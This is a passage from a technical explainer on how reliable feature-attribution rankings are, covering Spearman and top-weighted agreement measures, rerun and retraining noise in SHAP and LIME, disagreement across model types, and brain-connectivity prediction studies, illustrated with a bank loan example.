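A Spearman correlation can also mislead when the scores contain no noise. The number of features matters most for tabular models. If two rankings of $n$ features are unrelated, their correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For eight features this is 0.38, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For the bank's five features it is 0.5, and two random rankings have a correlation of 0.3 or more 34% of the time. One applicant's explanation therefore gives almost no evidence of whether the methods generally agree. The bank should compare explanations for many applicants, but even then it can't treat them as independent evidence if they share a model and a reference dataset.

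The attenuation formula has the same limitation. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) stresses that the formula holds for a population, not for each sample correlation. With eight features, a reliability of 0.3 estimated from two runs on one applicant is within a standard deviation of zero, so it is useless for correction.

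Models with many inputs have the opposite problem, because the random order of unimportant features largely determines the coefficient, as in the 100-word example. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compares explanations of images before and after small changes such as rotation. Its Spearman correlations cover all 150,528 values in an image's attribution map, while its top-k overlap measure uses the highest 100, or 0.07%.

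One common test of explanation methods replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. A low correlation is treated as a good sign, because an explanation should depend on what the model learned. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that, if negative rank covariances are excluded, the expected correlation is lowest when the two sets of ranks are unrelated, so a method that returned pure noise would get the best possible expected result.

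Ties can change the coefficient more than any real difference between methods. Suppose there are ten features. Method A gives nonzero scores only to the first and second, and method B only to the third and fourth. The methods agree on nothing except which six features don't matter. The correlation depends on what the software does with the zeros:

| Treatment of tied features | Spearman correlation |
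|---|---|
| Rank them in the order of the data columns | 0.90 |
| Give them their average rank | −0.25 |
| Break ties at random and take the expected correlation | −0.12 |

Breaking ties by column order produces spurious agreement because it puts the tied features in the same order for both methods. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) recommends using the expected correlation under random tie-breaking, which can be calculated without random draws. Explanation software often breaks ties more crudely. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studies how SHAP rankings change between reruns, states that its code leaves tied features in whatever order the sorting function returns. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) avoids one source of ties by switching off a default step in Kernel SHAP that can set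 the attributions of weak features to exactly zero.

The Spearman correlation also depends on whether features are ranked by signed or absolute scores, a choice that changed the order of the loan applicant's features earlier. If two methods give every feature attributions of the same size but opposite sign, their rankings have a correlation of 1 by absolute value and −1 by signed value.

Averaging over many predictions usually increases agreement between methods. Suppose each local score is the sum of a part that is the same for every applicant, with variance 1 across features, and a part specific to the applicant, with variance 4. If the methods agree entirely about the common part and not at all about the specific part, their correlation for one applicant is 1/(1+4) = 0.2. If the specific parts are independent between applicants and average to zero, then averaging the signed scores over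 100 applicants reduces the variance of the specific part to 0.04 and raises the correlation to 0.96. For an applicant who wants an explanation of one decision, the relevant correlation is still 0.2.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) shows a similar contrast in recordings of sleeping patients. Two attribution methods agreed very strongly on which recording channels mattered globally, but their local attributions agreed relatively poorly for some of the channels that ranked high globally, such as the pulse.

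Readers should also check whether the coefficient has been rescaled. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar convert it to $(\rho+1)/2$ so that it runs from 0 to 1, like the two measures they average it with to get an overall stability score. On this scale a random ordering scores 0.5 and the bank's 0.3 becomes 0.65. A random ordering therefore adds 0.17 to the overall score. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives LIME an overall score of 0.28 for one network on rotated images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and a random ordering would account for more than half of that.

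### Measures that favour the top of the ranking

People usually read only the first few features, so researchers often replace or supplement Spearman's coefficient with measures that concentrate on them. The Jaccard version of top-k overlap divides the number of features in both top-k lists by the number in at least one. Rank-biased overlap avoids a fixed cut-off. It calculates the share of features in common at each depth, first for the top feature, then for the top two and so on, and averages these shares with weights that decline down the list. With $A_\ell$ for the share in common at depth $\ell$ and $d$ features, Hwang and colleagues define it as

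$$(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d$$

A smaller $p$ puts more weight on the top ranks. Hwang and colleagues use $p = 1-1/d$, which is 0.8 for five features. Swapping the top two features then lowers the measure from 1 to 0.80, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.97. Spearman's coefficient is 0.9 in both cases.

Unlike a Spearman correlation, these measures don't average zero for unrelated rankings, so the table compares the bank's two conflicting rankings with the average for random ones.

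| Measure | Bank's two rankings | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.30 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.20 | 0 |
| Top-3 Jaccard overlap | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p$ = 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p$ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The bank's two methods have a rank-biased overlap of 0.68, only slightly higher than the value for random rankings. With more weight on the top ranks, the methods agree less than chance would predict, because they give different main reasons for the decision. Top-weighted measures are better suited to how people use explanations, but a data scientist should report the value for random rankings alongside them, especially when there are few features.

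Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives an example in which the measures differ for the same pair of text explanations. One explanation is for a person's description of a rash, and the other is for a version that replaces a few words with near-synonyms, such as "worried" with "alarmed". The Jaccard overlap between the explanations is 0.40, rank-biased overlap is 0.48 or 0.54 depending on $p$, and a measure labelled Kendall is 0 because no position contains the same word in both. With partial credit for synonyms, the Jaccard overlap rises to 0.64 and rank-biased overlap to between 0.85 and 0.89. The labels also need checking, because Burger's "Spearman" measure is based on Spearman's footrule, which adds up the absolute differences in position, and isn't the correlation coefficient.

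### Reference models for repeated runs

Two runs of the same method should agree much better than chance, so comparing them with random rankings sets a low standard. Hwang and colleagues therefore simulate moderately noisy runs as a reference, using one model for scores and another for ranks.

For scores, they use a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total at random among several parts. The total attribution is always 0.4, and on average a chosen share $w$ of it goes to the top third of the features. If that top group has $m$ of the $d$ features, the expected squared distance between two simulated explanations $X$ and $Y$ is

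$$E\,\|X-Y\|^2 = \frac{2(0.4)^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1-\frac{w^2}{m}-\frac{(1-w)^2}{d-m}\right)$$

where a larger $\kappa$ means less variation. They try shares of 0.6 to 0.8 and values of $\kappa$ from 5 to 15, and use the lowest resulting distance as the threshold. For eight features this is about 0.116.

For ranks, Hwang and colleagues use the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs of features they reverse. A ranking that reverses $j$ pairs has a probability proportional to $q^j$. At $q=0$ every run gives the central ranking, and as $q$ approaches 1 all rankings become equally likely. With only two features, the flip rate is $q/(1+q)$, or 29% at $q=0.4$. They simulate 20,000 pairs of rankings at each of three values of $q$ (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5), calculate the average distance between the two rankings in a pair, and again take the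 lowest average as the threshold.

These thresholds give a sense of scale, and Hwang and colleagues say the ranges aren't confidence intervals. The thresholds are still easy to misread, because the one for scores ignores how large an explanation's attributions are. If the attributions total only 0.08, a rerun could replace the single important feature with a different one and the distance would be only 0.113, which is below the threshold. This may help explain why almost no pairs of runs exceeded the threshold for scores while many exceeded the one for ranks.

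The threshold for the top three features has the opposite weakness. The Jaccard distance (one minus the overlap) between two lists of three can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. With eight features and $q=0.3$, the average is about 0.3, so a single change in the top three exceeds it. Pairs of rankings drawn from the reference model would exceed it 57% of the time. For one type of neural network, Hwang and colleagues report that 24% to 49% of pairs exceeded the threshold, depending on the dataset. The top three therefore changed often, but less often than in the reference model.

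The choice of $q$ is also partly circular. Hwang and colleagues chose values around 0.4 because these matched the variation they observed, so the reference can show that one dataset or method is less stable than another but not how much instability is acceptable. The Mallows model also ignores the gaps between attribution values, so a swap between first and second place is no less likely than a swap lower down, although in practice the top features are often further apart.

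### Large changes that leave the ranking intact

Spearman correlation can be high even when the attributions themselves change a lot. Patel trained a random forest on twelve features to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Without retraining the model, Patel then replaced each person's exact age in its input with the midpoint of an age band. Patel tried three, five and ten bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and used Kernel SHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions with exact and banded ages.

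Patel judged the size of each change by comparing it with the change from rerunning the same method on the original data. With three bands of equal width, the median change in Kernel SHAP's attribution for age was 0.0215, 59 times the median change between reruns. In the condition with the smallest effect, the ratio was 2.4. But the median Spearman correlation between the original and new rankings never fell below 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same.

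With twelve features, a correlation of 0.979 corresponds to one feature moving two places and the two it passes moving one place each. The ranking changed little because only age was altered, and a feature changes rank only if its attribution moves by more than the gap to its neighbour. The ratio of 59 is the size of the change relative to the noise, which was very small, not relative to those gaps. Someone who wants a list of the main reasons for a prediction could ignore the difference between exact and banded ages, but it matters to someone who wants to know how much age contributed.

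Patel shows that, for Kernel SHAP, banding the ages in this way is equivalent to explaining the same model for a person of a slightly different age against slightly different reference data, so the changes were not errors in SHAP. The predictions barely changed, with at most 5.8% of people moving to a different predicted class.

LIME's rankings in the same study show how shared errors can distort a comparison. Two reruns on the original data had a median correlation of 0.944, but the rankings with exact and banded ages had a median correlation of at least 0.986. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1.04, which would suggest that LIME is more consistent when the data change than when they stay the same. But Patel used the same random draws for the exact and banded versions and different draws for the reruns. The comparison between exact and banded ages therefore leaves out most of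 LIME's sampling noise, and Patel warns against reading the higher correlation as a gain in stability.

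## How much attributions vary, and from what source

Noise can explain a low correlation between two methods only if there is enough of it, and the amount varies widely. When Hwang and colleagues reran Kernel SHAP on a fixed neural network, the top feature differed between runs in 43% of comparisons on one credit dataset and 4% on another. The bank therefore can't take its reliabilities from another study, but published measurements show which sources of noise tend to be large, and under what conditions.

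### Reruns on a fixed model

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed a test of whether the top ranks in a single run would survive if the sampling noise averaged away. It compares the top feature with every feature below it, using the standard errors of the scores, and corrects for the fact that the top feature is the one that happened to score highest. If the runner-up is the closest rival, the test reduces to

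$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_1^2+\hat\sigma_2^2}} > z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where $\hat\sigma_1$ and $\hat\sigma_2$ are the standard errors and $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of error. At $\alpha$ = 0.05, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 times the noise in the difference. If the top feature passes, the test moves on to the second, and it continues until a feature fails.

Goldwasser and Hooker trained small neural networks on five datasets, picked 30 cases from each, and ran two SHAP estimators 50 times per case. On the German Credit data, which has 20 features in their version, the significance test typically verified one rank at $\alpha$ = 0.05 and two at $\alpha$ = 0.2. In more than a quarter of the cases, it couldn't verify even the top feature at $\alpha$ = 0.05.

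The top feature can stay the same in most reruns even if the test often fails to verify its rank. If the true gap between two features is 1.5 times the noise, the flip-rate formula gives a 7% chance that a rerun will reverse them, yet the test will verify their order in only 32% of runs. A failed test means that one run contains too little evidence to verify the order, which may still be right.

When the test verified a ranking, it was rarely wrong. The highest error rate for any case was 4% at $\alpha$ = 0.05 and 12% at $\alpha$ = 0.2. Goldwasser and Hooker had no exact Shapley values, so they treated the most common ranking in the 50 runs as the truth. This assumption is usually safe, but it can fail when some scores are much noisier than others. For example, if one feature scores almost exactly 1.0 in every run and two others average 0.9 with enormous noise, the first feature has the highest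 true score but ranks first in only about a quarter of runs.

More sampling reduces this kind of noise, but as with averaging over models, separating two features whose scores are half as far apart takes four times as many samples. One of Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithms uses this relationship to allocate more samples to features with close scores. For one person in a census dataset, it used only the initial 100 samples for marital status because that feature ranked first by a wide margin. A second, more cautious algorithm can work with Kernel SHAP. Even with up to 50,000 samples, it could often determine which five features ranked highest, but it determined their order too rarely for an error rate to be calculated on any of the five datasets at $\alpha$ = 0.1.

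LIME was harder to stabilise. The version Goldwasser and Hooker tested selects features one at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. They adapted an existing procedure that keeps generating random points, up to 100,000, until each choice is statistically clear. It gave no results for the top five features on two of the five datasets. On the other three it made no errors, but they counted only cases in which it reached a decision in at least 90% of runs. This is evidence that the procedure's decisions can be trusted, but not that LIME's rankings are stable in general.

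Conti and colleagues, who did 50 reruns on each of 50 cases, measured how far down the ranking the features' score distributions stay separate. Their distance between two distributions is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. They define the reliable part of a ranking as the longest top section in which every pair of features has a distance of at least 0.9. If the scores are normal with equal and independent noise, a distance of 0.9 corresponds to a gap between mean scores of 1.89 standard deviations of the difference, or a flip rate of about 3%. This makes the threshold nearly as strict as Goldwasser and Hooker's test at the 0.05 level.

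To calibrate the measure, they included a baseline that assigns random scores. For a random forest, the table shows the share of cases in which each method's reliable section was no longer than the baseline's.

| Dataset | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 0% | 18% | 96% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 10% | 34% |
| Heart disease | 16% | 20% | 64% |
| Mobile phone prices | 2% | 0% | 82% |

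DiCE, which looks for changes to the input that would alter the prediction, was often no better than random. LIME usually beat random, but with logistic regression on the heart disease data it failed to do so in 60% of cases. Although LIME fits a linear model and logistic regression is nearly linear, LIME can still fail if the attributions are close together or it draws too few points.

Conti and colleagues acknowledge that the measure, the distance between two features' score distributions, can be large even when the features have the same average score, if one is much noisier than the other. The distance passes 0.9 when one feature is about eleven times as noisy as the other, although each would then rank first half the time.

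A group of features can also be more stable than its members. In the churn data, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60% of cases, but its top four were in only about 30%. The separation depends on where the wide gaps fall, so a fixed cut-off such as the top three may split a cluster of nearly equal features.

### Rerunning the explainer and retraining the model

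Hwang and colleagues compared explainer noise with training noise. In one set of runs, they kept the trained model and redrew the background, the 100-row reference dataset that Kernel SHAP uses. In the other, they retrained the model with different seeds and kept the explainer's settings. Each set had five runs, which gave ten pairs of explanations for every case. They tested a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (a gradient-boosting program) and two kinds of neural network.

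Retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did on Diabetes and German Credit, which had 313 and 790 training cases. The opposite was generally true on census income data and a consumer credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit, which had about 36,000 training cases each.

Larger datasets probably produce more consistent models, which would reduce training noise and leave explainer noise as the larger part of the variation. Background sampling also contributes. Two random draws of 100 rows from 313 share about 32 rows, which reduces the variance of a simple average by about a third compared with draws from a very large dataset. With 36,000 rows, the overlap is negligible.

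Explainer noise also differed greatly between datasets. These figures are for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with the trained model fixed:

| Dataset | Features | Two runs name different top features | Five runs don't all agree on the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

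Disagreement between two runs is what a user would see after running the explainer twice. Disagreement anywhere in a set of runs necessarily becomes more common as the number of runs grows, so studies that use different numbers of runs can't be compared on it. In a separate test on heart-rhythm data with 278 features, two runs disagreed about the top feature in 34% to 38% of comparisons and about the top three in 78% to 84%.

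Averages can hide cases like one German Credit applicant, whom the network rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. Five explanations of that rating gave the following results:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range of ranks | Runs in which it was in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
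| Credit history | 0.038 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This applicant is an extreme example. For the median applicant, three features ranked in the top three in at least four runs. But a lender who runs the explainer only once cannot tell which kind of applicant this is.

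Hwang and colleagues couldn't hold Kernel SHAP's random choice of feature subsets fixed. For the three datasets with ten features or fewer, they had enough compute to use every subset, so the background was the only source of explainer noise. German Credit has 65,536 subsets, and they used at most 1,024, so the differences they ascribe to the model also contain some explainer noise. Diabetes is therefore the cleaner evidence that training noise dominates on small datasets.

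Judging by the reported figures, most of the noise at 100 background rows seems to come from the choice of background rather than the choice of subsets. With 100 rows, the top-three sets for the FT-Transformer on German Credit differed between runs in 28% of comparisons. When every run used the entire training set as background, leaving only the choice of subsets to chance, the top three for neural networks still changed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced such changes from 49% to 19%.

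The design also varied each source only with the other fixed at a single setting, so it can't show whether some trained models are much harder to explain consistently than others. It compares distributions of distances and doesn't estimate each source's share of the variance.

### A control that points more strongly to the model

Caraker and colleagues ran a similar control on their breast-tumour data, which has 569 cases and 30 features. They called a pair of features unstable if its flip rate exceeded 10%.

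| What varied | Unstable pairs, of 435 | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP background of 50 rows, 20 draws | 47 (11%) | 3% |
| Kernel SHAP background of 200 rows, 20 draws | 18 (4%) | 2% |
| Neural network, 20 training runs | 380 (87%) | 28% |

Caraker and colleagues conclude that model instability exceeds explainer noise by about eight to one, a ratio of counts that depends on the 10% threshold. The flip-rate formula gives another rough comparison. If a pair flips 3% of the time because of one source and 28% because of another, noise from the second source has about 3.2 times the standard deviation, or ten times the variance.

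The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both find that training noise is larger on small datasets, and 569 cases is a small dataset. It would be a mistake to apply the eight-to-one ratio to a bank with tens of thousands of customers.

Several other differences push Caraker and colleagues' figures towards the model:

- They ranked features by average importance over many test cases, whereas Hwang and colleagues explained individual predictions. Averaging cancels any explainer noise that varies from case to case. It can't remove a change in the features on which a retrained network relies overall.
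- The tumour data contain near-duplicates, such as the radius, perimeter and area of the same cells. Retrained networks can divide the credit among these in many ways. Hwang and colleagues' main datasets have at most 16 features and fewer obvious duplicates.
- In Caraker and colleagues' experiments, each new seed also changed the division of the data into training and test cases. The 87% therefore probably includes sample noise and the effect of averaging over different people.

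They checked the last point with XGBoost. When each seed had a new train-test split, 162 pairs were unstable, compared with 102 when all seeds shared one split. They attribute the difference to the changing test cases, but a new split also changes the training cases, so some of the difference must be sample noise.

Caraker and colleagues directly compare training noise with sample noise only once, and the comparison is less informative than they suggest. Models that were trained on the same cases and differed only in XGBoost's internal random sampling produced 67 unstable pairs. Models trained with a fixed seed on different random selections of 80% of the cases produced 45. Caraker and colleagues describe sample noise as comparable or greater, which fits the highest flip rate in each set but not the number of unstable pairs. More importantly, any two of these selections share about 80% of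 their cases. For a simple average, selections that overlap this much show only a fifth of the variance of fresh samples of the same size, so an economist with new data would probably find well over 45 unstable pairs.

Retraining can greatly change the explanation an individual loan applicant receives. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 XGBoost models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43% received different main reasons from different models. A bank that kept one model and used an exact explainer would not see this variation, because each applicant's reason would stay the same until the bank retrained the model.

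To find out how common such instability is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features had a measured flip rate above 10%. They call this a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will detect a pair with a true flip rate of exactly 10% only 32% of the time. But that calculation is for one pair, and a dataset counts as unstable if any of its pairs has a measured rate above 10%. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% will exceed that threshold by chance 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. Instability was found in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more. The same effect probably explains part of this difference, since more features mean more pairs. The survey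 shows that unstable pairs are common, but the 68% figure could just as easily be an overestimate as an underestimate.

### Whether methods agree about which pairs are unstable

If instability comes from the data and the model, the same pairs of features should be unstable under different explanation methods. Caraker and colleagues tested this on the tumour data with Tree SHAP and permutation importance. They found 180 unstable pairs (41%) with Tree SHAP and 396 (91%) with permutation importance. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable under Tree SHAP, 175 (97%) were also unstable under permutation importance.

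They take the overlap as confirmation that the features' correlations drive the instability and the attribution algorithm does not. But permutation importance called nearly everything unstable. If the two sets of pairs were unrelated, the expected overlap would still be 180 × 396/435, or about 164 pairs. The excess is only 11. The full breakdown gives a better sense of the relationship:

| | Unstable under Tree SHAP | Stable under Tree SHAP |
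|---|---|---|
| Unstable under permutation importance | 175 | 221 |
| Stable under permutation importance | 5 | 34 |

Of the pairs that permutation importance ordered consistently, 13% were unstable under Tree SHAP, compared with 44% of the other pairs. Instability under the two methods is therefore associated, and the correlation of 0.46 between their flip rates is stronger evidence of this than the 97%. A reliable p-value for either figure would be hard to calculate because the 435 pairs come from only 30 features, and each feature appears in 29 pairs.

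Instability across methods could plausibly have a common cause, since any sensible method will have trouble ranking perimeter and area if a model relies on them about equally. But 221 pairs were unstable only under permutation importance, so the choice of method also matters a great deal.

Part of that difference is probably explainer noise. Tree SHAP is exact for a given model, so all of its flips come from changes in the model or the data. Permutation importance also varies with the random shuffles. In a dataset full of near-duplicates, shuffling one feature may also barely reduce the model's accuracy, because the others carry the same information. Many features would then have importances close to zero, with tiny gaps between them. Caraker and colleagues instead propose that SHAP's averaging over subsets of features reduces the variance of its scores. Their experiment doesn't distinguish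 between these explanations.

Two other methods gave results similar to those of permutation importance. An approximation of SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a model's loss instead of its predictions, left 92% of pairs unstable, and a method similar to Boruta, a feature-selection algorithm, left 94%. Changing the boosting software had much less effect. With Tree SHAP-style attributions, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost each had between 160 and 183 unstable pairs.

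So the bank shouldn't assume its two methods are equally reliable on the same model. If one resembles Tree SHAP and the other permutation importance, the noisier method may be the main reason their correlation is low.

### Models that predict the same class

Retraining one type of model understates the variety of models that a bank could have chosen. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings from four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. It used only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total, and covered 93,510 pairs of explanations.

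The average Spearman correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. Of all pairs, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5. The differences affected the features that people look at. In a census dataset, explanations of XGBoost's income predictions tended to emphasise marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression emphasised education, sex and age. An auditor looking for reliance on sex could reach opposite conclusions about two models that made the same predictions.

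Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model is the structural cause, and that models with equivalent predictions can have different explanations. The second claim needs qualifying, because the models agreed on the class, but SHAP explains a score. One model might give an applicant a 55% probability of repayment and another 95%, and both would predict repayment. If two models gave the same score for every possible input, their exact SHAP values would be identical, given the same background and the same way of filling in features. The study's proof relies on this for tree-based models.

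A central control in the study is also weaker than it appears. Two XGBoost models trained on identical data with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had one of 0.369. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that training variance explains none of the gap. But XGBoost is deterministic unless the user turns on random subsampling, as Caraker and colleagues found when they got 50 identical rankings from 50 seeds. The study used default settings, which leave subsampling off. The control therefore very probably compared each model with a copy of itself, so it doesn't measure the effect of training noise in models that have some.

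Thackshanaramana used Tree SHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, so every comparison across model types also compared two SHAP programs, which may have used different backgrounds or output scales. In a smaller test on five datasets that used LIME for all the models, the average correlation was 0.658 between trees and 0.580 between trees and logistic regression. The gap was therefore 0.078, down from 0.261 with SHAP. Thackshanaramana argues that the gap shrank because LIME approximates every model with a linear one and so conceals their differences. That may be right, but the gap would also have shrunk if the different SHAP programs had caused part of it.

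Further results with neural networks help to show how much the type of model matters. The average correlation was 0.827 between two linear models, 0.717 between two tree-based models, and only 0.552 between two neural networks. Treating these figures as reliabilities gives a rough noise ceiling for comparisons across types:

| Types compared | Average correlation | Ceiling from agreement within types | Corrected correlation |
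|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The correction is only approximate, because two tree-based models such as XGBoost and a random forest are not repeated runs of one procedure. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement involving neural networks comes from variation among the networks. Agreement between two networks (0.552) was only slightly higher than agreement between a network and a tree-based model (0.509). Thackshanaramana concedes that this complicates the theory and suspects that the networks' random starting points caused it. More of the disagreement between linear and tree-based models remains after the correction.

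There is good reason to expect some disagreement between linear and tree-based models to remain. A linear model gives a feature the same weight for everyone, so its SHAP values can't reflect interactions, whereas a tree can learn that income matters more for large loans. Thackshanaramana offers a proof that the gap persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction. The gap can also persist without interactions, contrary to Thackshanaramana's claim that it disappears. Suppose the outcome is $x_1^2 + 0.5x_2$, which has no interaction, and both features are normally distributed around zero. A linear regression gives $x_1$ a weight near zero because a straight line can't capture its effect, while a tree-based model can capture it and will often rank $x_1$ first.

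Each ranking may describe its own model correctly, so these differences aren't noise in the auditor's sense. For the economist who wants to know what drives repayment, the choice between a linear model and a tree adds uncertainty that repeatedly retraining either model won't reveal.

### Rankings of words

Text models have many more features per prediction, and their top word can be unstable even when overall agreement is high. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on newsgroup posts, using 1,000 word features. The rankings from different models had an average correlation of 0.905, and only two pairs of words had flip rates above 10%. Yet the most important word was unstable across models in 60% of the posts, and the top three were unstable in 91%. The highest-ranked words in a single post can have nearly equal importance, even if their overall importance hardly changes across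 models.

They also fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews with five different seeds and ranked words by attention in each model. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.956, and 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable, including "not" and "bad". Training for three epochs instead of one didn't change the percentage. With only five models, a pair exceeds the 10% threshold if one model orders it differently from the others, so the 14.5% isn't comparable with the 41% for the tumour data, where the flip rates came from 50 models. All five models also started from the same pretrained network, and networks trained from scratch might differ more.

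Caraker and colleagues found much more instability in an earlier version of the test, which imitated different training runs by adding random noise to DistilBERT's attention weights instead of retraining. With the noise, 88% of neighbouring pairs were unstable and the average correlation fell to 0.637. They report that the noise was much larger than the changes fine-tuning makes, about 0.02 per weight compared with 0.001. They interpret the 88% as reflecting the range of models that could fit the data, but they don't report whether the altered networks still classified reviews correctly. The fine-tuned models are the better guide to what a user would see after retraining.

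## Whether stronger signal gives stable rankings, and whether stable rankings are correct

Attributions tend to be more stable when the outcome is easier to predict, but a model that predicts poorly can still have stable attributions. The brain-scan study from the earlier head-motion example found both, sometimes in the same model.

### Predicting behaviour from brain connections

Chen and colleagues used brain scans of 5,260 unrelated American children at rest. They calculated how closely activity rose and fell together in every pair of 419 brain regions, which gave 87,571 features per child. They used these features to predict 36 measures of behaviour: 16 of cognition, such as vocabulary and working memory, 11 of mental health, and 9 of personality traits related to impulsivity.

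They grouped the scanning sites into ten clusters and split the clusters in half in all 126 possible ways. For each split, they trained one model on each half (about 2,630 children) and compared the two models' feature scores. The halves had no children in common, so the comparison includes sample noise. They also tested each model on the other half and measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour.

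Kernel ridge regression predicts a child's behaviour from that of children with similar brain connectivity. The behavioural measures it predicted more accurately also had more reliable feature scores. Across the 36 measures, the correlation between accuracy and reliability was 0.97 for the model's raw weights, 0.78 for the Haufe-transformed weights, and 0.94 for the simple association between each connection and the behaviour, which needs no predictive model. Every measure used the same children and connections, so the differences must come from the behavioural measures. Some behaviours may depend more strongly on brain connectivity, and some tests may measure behaviour more precisely.

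The pattern disappears in a comparison of different types of model on the same kind of outcome. These are the averages for cognition:

| Model | Accuracy | Reliability of Haufe-transformed weights | Reliability of the model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Linear ridge regression | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| LASSO | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

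The last column shows the raw weights for the three regression models and a version of permutation importance for the random forest. Linear ridge regression predicted best, but its Haufe-transformed weights were less reliable than those of kernel ridge regression. The forest's value was only 0.01 because it had 100 trees with at most 15 splits each. It could therefore use no more than 1,500 of the 87,571 connections, and two such forests will mostly use different ones.

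In the first row, kernel ridge regression's predictions had a correlation of only 0.16 with the children's actual cognition scores, so they explained about 3% of the variation. For the same models, the Haufe-transformed weights had a reliability of 0.75, and the raw weights had a reliability of 0.16. Weak prediction can't explain that difference, because the data and the models were the same. More data didn't remove it either, since the Haufe-transformed weights were more reliable with 200 children than the raw weights were with 2,630.

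Rankings can differ considerably even at a reliability of 0.75, which counts as excellent by a common convention. If the scores are normally distributed, two halves whose scores have a correlation of 0.75 will rank 23% of feature pairs in opposite orders and share only about a third of their top 1% of features. With a correlation of 0.16, they will rank 45% of pairs in opposite orders and share about 3% of those top features.

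### Why the two kinds of weight differ

Correlation between features can produce a large gap in reliability between the two kinds of weight. Suppose connections A and B have a correlation of 0.9, C is independent of both, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. The Haufe score of A is then its own weight plus 0.9 times the weight of B. Two samples of children might give these results:

| Connection | Raw weight, sample 1 | Raw weight, sample 2 | Haufe score, sample 1 | Haufe score, sample 2 |
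|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.118 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The correlation between the two samples is −0.96 for the raw weights and 0.98 for the Haufe scores. The combined effect of A and B is similar in both samples, and the Haufe transform gives most of that effect to each of them, so A and B both clearly rank above C.

The order of A and B is no more stable than before. The difference between their Haufe scores is always 0.1 times the difference between their raw weights, so both orders flip together. A researcher who sees a reliability of 0.98 could easily overlook this.

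Chen and colleagues recommend against interpreting raw weights, because the weights remained unreliable even with thousands of participants. That is good advice for a neuroscientist studying children in general, but not for someone auditing one linear model, because the raw weights determine exactly how that model uses its inputs.

### Smaller samples and a predictable outcome

The study followed up a more pessimistic one. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, repeatedly drew 400 unrelated people from a group of 958 young adults and trained models on two halves of 200. They predicted three measures of cognition from 70,500 brain connections, and the sex of the participants from the same connections. The results for linear ridge regression were:

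| Outcome | Accuracy | Reliability of raw weights | Reliability of Haufe-transformed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Overall cognition | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Crystallised intelligence | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Sex | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

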